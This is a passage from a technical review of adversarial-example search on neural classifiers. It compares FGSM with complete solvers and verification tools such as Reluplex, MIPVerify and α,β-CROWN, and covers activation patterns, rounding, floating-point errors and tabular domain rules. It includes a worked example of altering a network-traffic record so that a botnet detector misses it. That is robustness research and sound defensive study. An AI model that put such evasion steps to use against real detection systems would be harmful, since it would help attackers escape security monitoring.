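With the same ten-minute limit, DeepConcolic succeeded more often than PyCT on both networks, although Yu and colleagues conclude that PyCT is much better at finding adversarial examples. PyCT might have done better in that time if it had started with 32 pixels, but they did not report that test. DeepConcolic's successful attacks were also much faster, averaging 5 seconds on the smaller network and 30 on the larger one, compared with 317 and 526 seconds for PyCT with 32 pixels.

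The time limit probably also explains much of PyCT's drop from 73% on the larger network in the earlier test to 18.0% here. Successful attacks with 32 pixels took an average of 722 seconds in the earlier test, longer than the ten minutes allowed in this one.

Yu and colleagues set DeepConcolic to maximise neuron coverage and measure distance by L-infinity, whereas they limited PyCT by the number of pixels it could change. They did not run FGSM on either network, so these rates do not show how either constraint-based tool would compare with it.

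## Searching beyond one activation pattern

A solver can find the adversarial examples that a fixed activation pattern excludes if it also searches the other patterns. A search that covers every pattern possible within epsilon is complete, but it is difficult because the number of patterns can double with every extra ReLU unit.

Researchers have tested complete searches against PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) has the most direct comparison with FGSM, but their search was not complete as they ran it. FGSM succeeded on 17.5% to 97.2% of MNIST images and their method on 52.3% to 98%, depending on how much the attack could change the image.

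### Splitting a network into cases

Take the two-unit network from the previous section again, with x₁ at 0.6, x₂ at 0.4 and A as the correct answer. Suppose an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.15. The sum inside unit 1 then lies between 0.35 and 1.25, so unit 1 is on for every allowed input. The sum inside unit 2 lies between −0.75 and 0.15, so unit 2 can be on or off. The solver has two cases to check:

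- With unit 2 off, B scores 0.3 and A scores at least 0.35, so B can't win.
- With unit 2 on, B wins if 5x₂ − 4x₁ is above 0.7. Setting x₁ to 0.45 and x₂ to 0.55 gives 0.95, so this input is an adversarial example.

With an epsilon of 0.1, the sum inside unit 2 never rises above zero, so only the "off" case remains. A then scores at least 0.5, which proves that no adversarial example exists within 0.1.

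Each ReLU unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, and 30 give more than a billion. DeepCheck's small MNIST network probably has 30 ReLU units. A solver rarely has to check every case, because if the constraints conflict after it has fixed a few units, it can rule out all the cases that share those choices.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, adapts the simplex method for linear programming to ReLU networks. It treats each unit's weighted sum and output as separate variables and lets them temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then corrects these violations one at a time and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if the unit repeatedly needs correction. Huang and colleagues explain that splitting turns the simplex method's single search path into a tree. The original tests used networks with 300 ReLU units. Marabou,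 the 2019 successor to Reluplex, also handles other piecewise-linear functions and can divide a problem into parts and solve them in parallel.

### Marking each unit with a 0 or a 1

Mixed-integer programming puts all the cases into one problem. It works like linear programming, except that some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each undecided unit a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Let z be the unit's weighted sum, y its output, and l and u a lower and an upper bound on z. The ReLU function is then equivalent to these constraints:

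- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u × a
- y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a is 0, the constraint y ≤ u × a becomes y ≤ 0. Since y ≥ 0, y must be 0, and y ≥ z then requires z to be zero or less. If a is 1, the constraint with l becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this makes y equal to z, which can't be negative because y ≥ 0.

In the example with an epsilon of 0.15, unit 2 has l = −0.75 and u = 0.15, so the two constraints that contain a are y ≤ 0.15a and y ≤ z + 0.75(1 − a).

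The bounds must hold for every input the attacker may use, or the solver can miss an adversarial example. Bounds that are too wide are still correct, but they slow the search. The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that includes some solutions the network can't produce. If this relaxed program has no solution, the solver can rule out the case without splitting it further. For example, when z is 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed program allows an output of up to 0.125 with bounds of −0.75 and 0.15, and up to 5 with bounds of −10 and 10, so it rules out much less with the wider bounds.

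Tjeng and colleagues first compute bounds with interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. This is fast but gives wide bounds. They then use linear programming to tighten the bounds, but only for units that could still be either on or off. A unit that is always on or always off needs no 0/1 variable.

This preparation greatly reduces the search. On one convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units, an average of only 121 units remained undecided at an epsilon of 0.1. Those 121 units could form about 10³⁶ patterns, but the solver examined an average of fewer than two subproblems per image and took 3.5 seconds in total. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, the average time rose to 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing bounds for later layers.

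Training also affects how long the search takes. A network with the same architecture but trained on PGD examples had 546 undecided units on average, and the search took 136 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues found that search time depended more on the number of undecided units than on the total number.

### Adversarial examples that PGD missed

For five of their networks, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each image in the MNIST test set has an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation. Their error rates convert to the following success rates. "Certified training" here means training a network to minimise a provable upper limit on its worst-case loss.

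| Network | Epsilon | PGD | Complete search | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 5.2% | 6.0% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 5.5% | 6.7% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 12.8% | 16.2% | 21% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 17.7% | 30.9% | 43% |

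Each row is a separate network, trained to resist changes of the size shown. The complete search found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for some on which PGD failed. PGD was much more likely to miss an image if its nearest adversarial example was almost epsilon away.

The gap would be smaller on networks with ordinary training, where PGD often succeeds on nearly every image and a complete search could add few successes. Tjeng and colleagues compared their search with PGD, not FGSM. But a clipped FGSM step stays within the region they searched, so FGSM could not have exceeded the complete search's success rates on these five networks.

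Other networks were harder for the solver. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, it left about 16% of test images unresolved on a network with only 500 units, but just 0.31% on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units. However, the larger network misclassified 73% of clean images, which needed no search.

### The smallest possible change

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to measure how close a gradient attack comes to the smallest change that causes a misclassification. They started from an adversarial example made by the Carlini-Wagner attack and checked whether another existed within half its distance from the original input. If Reluplex found one, they searched for an even closer example. If it didn't, they had proved that the smallest change was larger than half the distance. They kept halving the range that could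 contain the smallest change until it was below 0.001, which takes about six searches from a starting distance of 0.042.

Each search was slow, so they used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy. They took ten images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong classes, which made 90 targeted attacks. They then repeated the test on a version of the network trained on PGD examples. These are the average L-infinity distances for the attacks on which Reluplex finished:

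| Training | Finished | Carlini-Wagner | Smallest possible | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack usually came close to the smallest possible change, but in many cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one it found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the true nearest adversarial example, gradient descent reached it, but random starting points helped little. The researchers also write that iterative attacks do substantially better than single-step methods such as FGSM, which was designed to show that neural networks behave linearly rather than to find the smallest change.

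Reluplex finished on both networks for 35 of the attacks. In these cases, adversarial training raised the average smallest change that fools the network from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can find a smaller change for those 35, which is a much stronger result than showing that existing attacks fail.

The factor might be different for the other 55. On the ordinary network, the Carlini-Wagner distance averaged 0.042 for the attacks on which Reluplex finished, but 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish when an adversarial example was nearby.

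### FGSM, DLV and JSMA on MNIST

Huang and colleagues' tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), makes the search finite by changing values in fixed steps. It can start at the input or at a hidden layer, where it selects the units whose values are furthest from the layer's average. It raises or lowers those values and checks whether the label changes. For changes in a hidden layer, the solver Z3 looks for an image that would produce the new values, and DLV discards the changes if there is none. The search can then continue in deeper layers with finer steps.

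Searching every combination of steps guarantees finding a misclassification only if the steps are small enough that the search can't miss one between two tested points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing such steps is impractical. In their example with two input features, DLV tested eight points around the original and the label never changed, although part of the region belonged to the other class. However, a search in the first hidden layer found a misclassified point.

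The comparison with FGSM and JSMA used 500 random images. DLV followed a single sequence of changes in the first hidden layer instead of trying every order, and it reported failure if it reached a limit of 75, 150 or 450 changed values. The network was presumably the MNIST classifier from the paper's other tests. That classifier had 12 layers, two of them convolutional, with 600,810 parameters and more than 99% accuracy.

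The results include L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. JSMA's theta setting controls how much it changes a pixel.

| Method and setting | Success rate | Average L2 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, epsilon 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, up to 75 values | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, up to 150 values | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
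| DLV, up to 450 values | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, theta 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, theta 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

FGSM succeeded more often than DLV in three of the nine pairings of their settings. At an epsilon of 0.2, it beat DLV with 75 values, with a smaller L2 distance but an L1 distance three times as large. At 0.4, it beat DLV with 75 or 150 values but made larger changes by both measures. DLV with 450 values narrowly beat FGSM at 0.4, with smaller changes. FGSM beat JSMA only when epsilon was 0.4 and JSMA's theta was 0.1, and its L2 distance was then about three times JSMA's and its L1 distance about twelve times.

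The distances are averages over successful attacks only and are evidently scaled by the number of pixels. Without scaling, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 would give an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L1 distance of 78.4, far above the 0.08 and 0.06 in the table. With scaling, FGSM's figures fit a change of the full epsilon to about 60% of the pixels, and clipping probably left most of the others unchanged. DLV's figures at 75 values fit a change of about 0.9 to roughly 35 pixels. An L-infinity limit of 0.4 would exclude such a change, so DLV and FGSM searched very different sets of images.

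The rates count any change of label, even on images the network had already misclassified, but this matters little because the network was 99% accurate. Rates of 17.5%, 70.9% and 52.3% do not correspond to whole numbers of images out of 500, so some runs may have used a different sample. FGSM was by far the fastest method. DLV took one to two minutes per image, and JSMA took about ten minutes to cover all ten classes.

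In a separate test on one image of a 7, Huang and colleagues let DLV follow many paths and change pixels directly. DLV found a smaller change than JSMA, with an L2 distance of 0.14 instead of 0.17. FGSM failed at epsilons up to 0.3 and succeeded at 0.4. A wider search might therefore have raised DLV's success rates on the 500 images or made its changes smaller.

### What verification tools can handle in 2026

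An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests tools that either prove a property of a neural network or find an input that violates it. For an image classifier, such an input is usually an adversarial example. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Marabou did not compete in 2026, although its developers supplied one of the benchmarks.

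The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute a lower limit on the margin over an entire region of inputs. If the limit is above zero, the region contains no adversarial example. Otherwise the tool can split a unit into "on" and "off" cases and compute tighter limits for each. It correctly settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

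The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, far beyond the few hundred units that Reluplex could handle. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of this network, but the number of parameters alone is a poor measure of how hard a proof is. Some of the properties allowed changes to only one pixel, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them.

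Some much smaller networks are harder. One benchmark uses six convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, all trained to make robustness easier to prove. Before the competition, the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 5% of the problems overall and on 14% of those from the worst network. The competition used 60 problems, chosen to include difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

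Software errors and rounding also limit these tools. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules for checking counterexamples. Earlier contests had allowed inputs slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could prove that no counterexample existed while another received credit for finding one.

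Several tools begin with a quick attack and start a proof only if the attack fails. NNV, which came fifth, tries a fixed number of sample inputs before its slower analysis, and a deliberately basic entrant called SuperSimple runs PGD. An early success avoids the slower work because a single counterexample settles a problem. Checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network, whereas a proof has to cover every allowed input.

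SuperSimple has no complete search and relies on PGD, a quick attack, for all its counterexamples, yet it found 1,007, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. It completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. More than half of each tool's counterexamples came from one benchmark of small text classifiers. Excluding that benchmark, SuperSimple found about two-thirds as many as α,β-CROWN. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, both tools found 33.

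These counts are not success rates, because the designers of several benchmarks removed problems that were easy to prove, and the designers of a vision-transformer benchmark also removed images on which PGD had succeeded. The counts also combine counterexamples found by a quick attack with those found by a complete search, so we can't tell from them how many α,β-CROWN found only by splitting cases.

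SoundnessBench gives the clearest evidence of what PGD can miss. The α,β-CROWN team built this benchmark around counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

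## Why FGSM can succeed where a constrained search fails

FGSM tries only one changed version of each image, yet it can beat a solver. It can't have a higher success rate than a complete search on the same images if the search set for each image includes FGSM's version and the search finishes and computes correctly. Whenever the network misclassifies FGSM's version, the set contains at least one adversarial example, so the search must find one too, though perhaps a different one.

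If a paper reports a higher rate for FGSM than for a solver, at least one of these explanations must be true:

- The two methods had different search sets.
- The solver skipped part of its search set.
- The solver ran out of time.
- A numerical error hid an adversarial example or spoiled the one that the solver found.
- The two rates count success differently.

FGSM and a constrained search can allow different images even if both use the same epsilon. For example, an unclipped FGSM image may contain pixel values outside the valid range, which the solver's constraints exclude.

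### Four searches of one small network

Network A has two features, two ReLU units and two classes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- margin = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.9

At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.2 and h₂ is 0. The margin is 0.3, so the network gives the correct label. Lowering x₁ or raising x₂ reduces the margin. With an epsilon of 0.2, FGSM does both and reaches (0.4, 0.6). There, h₁ falls to 0.8, the second unit switches on with h₂ at 0.2, and the margin drops to −0.5, so the attack succeeds.

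Three kinds of solver search give different results on the same input:

| Method | Smallest epsilon that works | Lowest margin found at epsilon 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Just above 0.117 | −0.5 |
| Solver, all patterns, both features | Just above 0.117 | −0.5 |
| Solver, all patterns, one feature | Just above 0.233 | 0.1 |
| Solver, original pattern, both features | None | 0.1 |

A solver that keeps the original activation pattern has to leave the second unit off, so x₁ can't fall below x₂. The margin in that region is x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which is never less than 0.1, so the solver can't find a solution however large epsilon is or however long it runs.

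Once the second unit is on, the margin is 3(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. It falls below zero when x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than 0.033. x₁ starts out 0.2 larger than x₂, so changing one feature alone means moving it by more than 0.233. If both change, each needs to move only half as far.

The one-feature search fails at an epsilon of 0.2 because epsilon limits how far the feature can move. Without that limit, the search could lower x₁ to 0.35, which would give a margin of −0.05. It would then beat FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1, which reaches only (0.5, 0.5) and a margin of 0.1.

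### When FGSM steps too far

FGSM can also fail where even a restricted search succeeds. Network B has one feature and this margin:

margin = 1.1 − 2 ReLU(x) + 5 ReLU(x − 0.6)

The margin is 0.1 at x = 0.5, falls until x reaches 0.6, and then rises. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.2 moves x to 0.7, where the margin is 0.2, so the attack fails. A solver with the same epsilon can return 0.6, where the margin is −0.1, without changing the activation pattern, because the second unit is still off there. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 also reaches 0.6.

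The network misclassifies only inputs between 0.55 and about 0.633, so FGSM succeeds with epsilons between 0.05 and 0.133 and fails with larger ones. Huang and colleagues state the usual rule that a larger epsilon leads to a higher success rate, which is generally true over many images but can fail for an individual image. A complete search avoids this problem because the search set for a larger epsilon contains the set for a smaller one. An experimenter can reduce FGSM's disadvantage by trying several smaller epsilons for each image and counting a success if any of them works.

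Training on FGSM examples can give a real network this shape. Kim, Lee and Lee attribute catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of resistance to PGD, to training only on changes of the maximum size. The network then resists the full step, but a shorter step in the same direction fools it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots a distorted boundary of this kind for an FGSM-trained model.

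*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) deliberately produced the collapse by training a ResNet-18 on images perturbed by single steps of 14/255 from random starting points. The loss then peaked in the middle of the allowed range, so a full FGSM step would overshoot the peak. FGSM's success rate on such a network could be close to zero even if a complete search found an adversarial example for almost every image.

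### A few pixels or all of them

DeepCheck and PyCT change a few pixels, while FGSM can change all of them. If the margin on a 784-pixel digit depended equally on every pixel, moving 32 pixels across the full range from 0 to 1 would lower it as much as moving all 784 by about 0.041. FGSM would have the greater effect at any larger epsilon. Real networks depend on some pixels much more than others, so tools that choose influential pixels can do better than this estimate suggests.

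PyCT's success rate on MNIST rose with the number of pixels it could change, but Yu and colleagues also gave it more time at each increase, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of the pixel limit.

The DLV results give better evidence, because the search method stayed the same while its success rate rose with the number of values it could change. A tight limit on the number of changes can clearly make a search succeed much less often. It is less certain how much of the gap between DLV and FGSM this limit explains, because DLV could also change each value much more than FGSM could. Running FGSM on only the pixels that a solver may change would help separate these effects, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Gopinath and colleagues did this.

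### Keeping the original activation pattern

Network A is an example in which fixing the activation pattern excludes every adversarial example. For real networks, the evidence is indirect. In tests by Gopinath and colleagues and by Sotoudeh and Thakur, FGSM changed the activation pattern, so a solver that keeps the pattern fixed could not have returned those FGSM images.

A solver limited to a fixed pattern might still have found other adversarial examples, as DeepCheck did for all ten of its first test images. So even though FGSM changes the pattern, that doesn't prove that a fixed pattern caused a solver to fail.

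The 2022 method that improved on DeepCheck lets units switch between active and inactive, but it also uses a different solver, so its higher success rate may not be due to the switching.

A more direct test would take each image that FGSM fooled and use a linear program to check whether any adversarial example within the same epsilon keeps the image's original activation pattern. If none does, the restriction alone explains the solver's failure on that image.

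### Time limits and lost constraints

Yu and colleagues' comparison of PyCT with DeepConcolic provides unusually clear evidence that time limits matter. Every PyCT failure was a timeout, and PyCT never solved all the constraints for any image, so none of the failures suggests that the image had no adversarial example. However, the results don't show how many failures would have become successes with more time.

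PyCT can also lose constraints because it can't carry a feature's formula through the exponential function, which it uses to compute tanh and sigmoid in recurrent networks. It records one last condition there and then continues with an ordinary number instead of the formula. Later branches no longer produce conditions on the original feature, so PyCT can't search them systematically.

This limitation may have mattered in the 12-hour test on film reviews. When PyCT could change one value, it solved all the constraints it had generated for two of the seven reviews and still found no adversarial example. A longer time limit would not have helped with those two. The result doesn't prove robustness, because PyCT may never have recorded the constraints that would have led to an adversarial example.

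The way a paper counts timeouts can change which method appears more successful. Suppose a solver finds adversarial examples for 60 of 100 images, proves that 10 have none and times out on the other 30. Its success rate is 60% if the timeouts count as failures, but about 86% if the paper leaves them out. The true share of vulnerable images is between 60% and 90%. An FGSM success rate of 65% would be higher than the first figure and lower than the second, and it would be consistent with the solver's results.

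Whether success is counted per image or per attempt can matter even more. DeepCheck's first test had a success rate of 100% per image but only 1.6% per attempt. FGSM's success rate is usually counted per image, so only the 100% figure is comparable with it.

### Searching for something other than a wrong label

DeepConcolic can stop before it finds an adversarial example because its goal is coverage. In network A, the smallest change that switches on the second unit moves the input just past (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is about 0.1 and the label is still correct. Both units have been on in at least one test, so coverage is complete and the tool can stop, although moving each feature by about another 0.017 would have changed the label.

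DeepConcolic's low success rates fit this explanation. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it could change every pixel but succeeded on fewer than 10% of images. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) also ran it with a coverage goal, on another network and 10,000 MNIST images, and its success rate was 2%.

The coverage goal is probably an important cause of the low rates, but neither study tested this by repeating the search with misclassification as the goal. Other possible causes include DeepConcolic's partly fixed activation pattern and Yu and colleagues' time limit. A limit on the number of pixels can't explain these results.

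### Solutions that disappear when rounded

An 8-bit image stores pixel values as whole numbers, but most attacks treat them as real numbers. A solver looking for the smallest change that works will return a point barely across the boundary between classes, and rounding can move that point back across it.

Suppose the feature in network B is a pixel with a value of 128, or about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The label changes at 0.55, which is 140.25 on the 8-bit scale. A solver that minimizes the change returns a value slightly above 140.25. Saving the image rounds it to 140, where the margin is 0.002 and the label is correct again. An FGSM step of 25 moves the pixel from 128 to 153, which is exactly 0.6, where the margin is −0.1. Because 153 is already an integer, saving the image doesn't change it, and the label stays wrong.

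Bu and colleagues measured this effect in 20 attack and verification tools. For each tool, they compared the success rate before and after converting the changed images back to whole pixel values. These are some of their results:

| Tool | Data | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Iterative FGSM | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA | ImageNet | 96% | 96% |
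| Box-constrained L-BFGS | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| DLV | MNIST | 90% | 90% |
| Planet | MNIST | 100% | 46% |
| MIPVerify | MNIST | 42% | 0% |

Planet and MIPVerify (Tjeng and colleagues' software for their mixed-integer method) are complete solvers. Many of the adversarial examples they found were no longer adversarial after the conversion, but almost all of FGSM's still were. All of DLV's remained adversarial because DLV changes values in steps chosen to survive the conversion.

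Readers can't use the table to rank the tools, because Bu and colleagues ran them on different networks and sometimes with different goals, and they warn against comparing the results. The sample sizes also varied, from 10,000 images for FGSM to 100 for MIPVerify and 20 for Planet. The drop within each row is more reliable, because both figures come from the same attack on the same images.

FGSM had a small loss in success rate because its epsilon of 0.3 equals 76.5 steps on the 8-bit scale, so the changed pixels fell halfway between two whole values. When Bu and colleagues changed epsilon to 76/255, the loss disappeared and the success rate was 98.55%.

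Another of their tests comes close to isolating distance from the boundary as the cause. In their original form, iterative FGSM and its momentum version lost no successes to rounding. Bu and colleagues then ran both attacks in Foolbox, a software package that can add a binary search to move the adversarial image back towards the original until the network only just misclassifies it. With the search switched on, rounding undid 90% of the successes. The software had also changed, but the binary search is by far the most likely cause.

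Carlini and Wagner had already noted that rounding rarely affects FGSM at an epsilon of 0.1 but matters for their own attack, which makes much smaller changes. They count an attack as successful only if it still works after the image is rounded. If rounding undoes an attack, they can repair it by changing one pixel at a time to a nearby whole number. Bu and colleagues tested a version with this repair on MNIST and found that it recovered many of the examples lost to rounding without making the changes larger.

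Bu and colleagues argue that complete solvers become incomplete when applied to actual image files. A solver may return a solution that stops working after rounding and never look for another that would survive, which lowers its success rate. In network B, for instance, a pixel value of 141 gives a margin of −0.006 and survives because it needs no rounding. But if a solver correctly proves that no adversarial example exists among the real numbers, none exists among whole pixel values either.

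One remedy is to require a margin some distance below zero. In network B, rounding moves the pixel by at most half a step, which changes the margin by less than 0.004 near the solution. If the required margin is −0.004 or lower, rounding can't restore the correct label.

Text has the same problem on a larger scale, because the nearest real word may be far from the numbers a solver returns. Some DeepCheck solutions stopped working when their numbers were replaced with real words. Gopinath and colleagues attribute this to these gaps and to the changes in activation pattern that the replacement causes, but they don't report how often it happened. FGSM would face the same difficulty if it changed the numbers that represent words.

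### Proofs that fail because of floating-point errors

Computers store most real numbers approximately and round after each calculation. A solver and the network it analyses may do the same arithmetic in a different order and get slightly different answers. The solver can then report that an image is safe even though the network, when run, misclassifies an allowed modification of that image.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and, from each dataset, chose 32 images that MIPVerify had verified as safe. They darkened each image until it was barely safe according to MIPVerify, aiming for a point where darkening it by another ten-millionth would reverse the verdict. Then they used MIPVerify to find the allowed change with almost the lowest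 margin. Starting from the changed image, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that reduced the margin.

Repeating the attack on five implementations of the same convolution arithmetic gave 320 cases. In 82 of them, the attack found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. These results are good evidence that rounding error was the cause, because each adversarial example was inside the search set and MIPVerify had finished its search.

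Jia and Rinard also used a step like FGSM's to find inputs that contradicted a proof from CROWN, a faster tool that computes a guaranteed lower limit on the margin. They built a network whose first class scores zero for every allowed input in exact arithmetic and whose other class always scores 0.0000001. CROWN's bound implied that the label could not change. Jia and Rinard multiplied the network's weights together to get the gradient, moved the input by epsilon times the gradient's sign, and added tiny random changes. They found misclassified inputs on all five implementations.

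Errors this small are unlikely to explain a large gap between success rates. Jia and Rinard either designed the network themselves or adjusted images until the lowest margin was almost zero, and few ordinary test images would lie that close to the boundary. They also warn against relying on a simple safety buffer, such as proving robustness for an epsilon of 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, because the true error could be larger than the buffer.

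Programming mistakes may be more common, given how many tools made errors in the 2026 verification competition. FGSM takes little computation and can catch some of these mistakes if it is run on every image that a solver has reported as safe, with the same epsilon and pixel range. If FGSM fools the network on any of them, either the solver's result is wrong or the two methods were not searching the same set.

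## Attacks on data that must obey rules

A small change to a loan application or network record can break domain rules, whereas an image with slightly changed pixels is still an image. FGSM ignores these rules, so its success rate on tabular data (records with one column per feature) can include inputs that no attacker could submit. PGD also ignores them, and it produced no valid records in the botnet test mentioned earlier. An evolutionary search succeeded on every record in that test without breaking a rule. Newer gradient attacks that account for the rules do much better, and on some datasets they beat the evolutionary search.

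### Why FGSM breaks the rules

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four types of domain rule. Some features can't change, some must stay within upper and lower bounds, and some must be whole numbers or categories. The fourth type links features to each other. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

Clipping enforces the bounds, and an attacker can leave the fixed features out of the step. The other two types are harder to satisfy, because FGSM moves every remaining feature by epsilon on its own scale. Counts stop being whole numbers, and a total can stop matching the sum of its parts. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) explains that limiting the size of a change does not preserve correlations between features or the boundaries between categories. In its plot of the Adult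 census dataset, the FGSM examples lie visibly apart from the real records.

A defender may be able to reject such a record without using the classifier. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of network traffic that uses the UDP protocol but carries flags that exist only in TCP. A system could discard this traffic immediately.

### One record, step by step

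Suppose a linear classifier labels network traffic as botnet traffic if its score is above zero. To compute the score, it divides the number of connections by its maximum of 10 and the number of kilobytes by its maximum of 100, multiplies each result by a weight, and adds the two products and a constant of 0.8. An attacker who controls a botnet wants a score below zero. With an epsilon of 0.04, the attacker can change the number of connections by up to 0.4 and the amount of data by up to 4 kilobytes.

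| Feature | Weight | Original | After FGSM | After repair | A valid adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections (whole number) | 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Protocol (fixed; TCP is 1, UDP is 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Kilobytes sent | 1 | 30 | 26 | 26 | 30 |
| Kilobytes received | −1 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total kilobytes (sent + received) | −5 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 54 |
| Score | | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.12 | −0.04 |

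FGSM lowers the score to −0.20, so the classifier no longer detects the botnet. But the new record has 3.6 connections, a protocol that is neither TCP nor UDP, and a total of 54 kilobytes when its parts add up to 50. Rounding the number of connections, restoring the protocol and recalculating the total raises the score to 0.12, and the classifier detects the botnet again.

The last column shows that a valid adversarial example existed. FGSM reduced the kilobytes sent because that feature has a positive weight. But under the rule, sending less data also reduces the total, whose weight is −5, so the change raises the score overall. The attacker should have left the kilobytes sent unchanged and increased only the data received.

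### How often a standard attack breaks the rules

Sheatsley and colleagues measured this on two datasets, using rules learned from the data. Their learning method starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. For example, if SSH appears only with TCP in the data, the method keeps a rule against SSH over UDP. They learned 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD, a network intrusion dataset they had reduced to 11 features, and 1,995 for a phishing dataset with 10 features.

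Sheatsley and colleagues then ran PGD for up to 35 steps of 0.01 and checked its output against the rules. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the examples from each dataset broke a rule, and the highest share was 82%. They didn't run FGSM, so these figures apply only to PGD.

A learned rule only describes the data it was learned from, so some "impossible" records may just be rare. As a check, rules learned from the training data alone were applied to unaltered test records. They rejected 1.7% of the network records and 0.45% of the phishing records, far too few to explain the result for PGD.

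Their other well-known figure, a gain in accuracy of up to 34%, comes from repairing the PGD examples. For each invalid record, a solver tried to satisfy every rule by changing at most 20% of the features. When the researchers ran the unchanged model on the results, its accuracy on the phishing data recovered by 34%.

Part of this gain comes from scoring a record as correctly classified when the solver couldn't repair it, which happened with about 40% of PGD's phishing examples. The gain also depends on the attack. The study's own method, which changes one feature at a time, broke the rules in no more than 10% of cases after ten steps, and the solver could repair nearly all its examples. The 34% figure is therefore for PGD followed by this repair, and the gain could be smaller against a better attack.

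### Repair with a solver

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to repair PGD's output in their 2021 study. They used Gurobi, a mathematical programming solver, to search for a valid record close to each PGD example and still within epsilon of the original. On the botnet data, Gurobi found one every time, but the network classified every repaired record correctly. On the loan data, it could repair only 2.43% of the records, and the network also classified those correctly.

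In both studies the solver was given the rules but not the network, so nothing steered it towards a wrong label. A constraint-based method given both could search for inputs that are both valid and misclassified, but neither study tested one. The mixed-integer methods described earlier already accept whole numbers and linear equations, so "total = sent + received" would be one more constraint. The formula for loan instalments would be harder because it raises a function of the interest rate to a power, which a linear solver can only approximate.

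### Adding a penalty for broken rules

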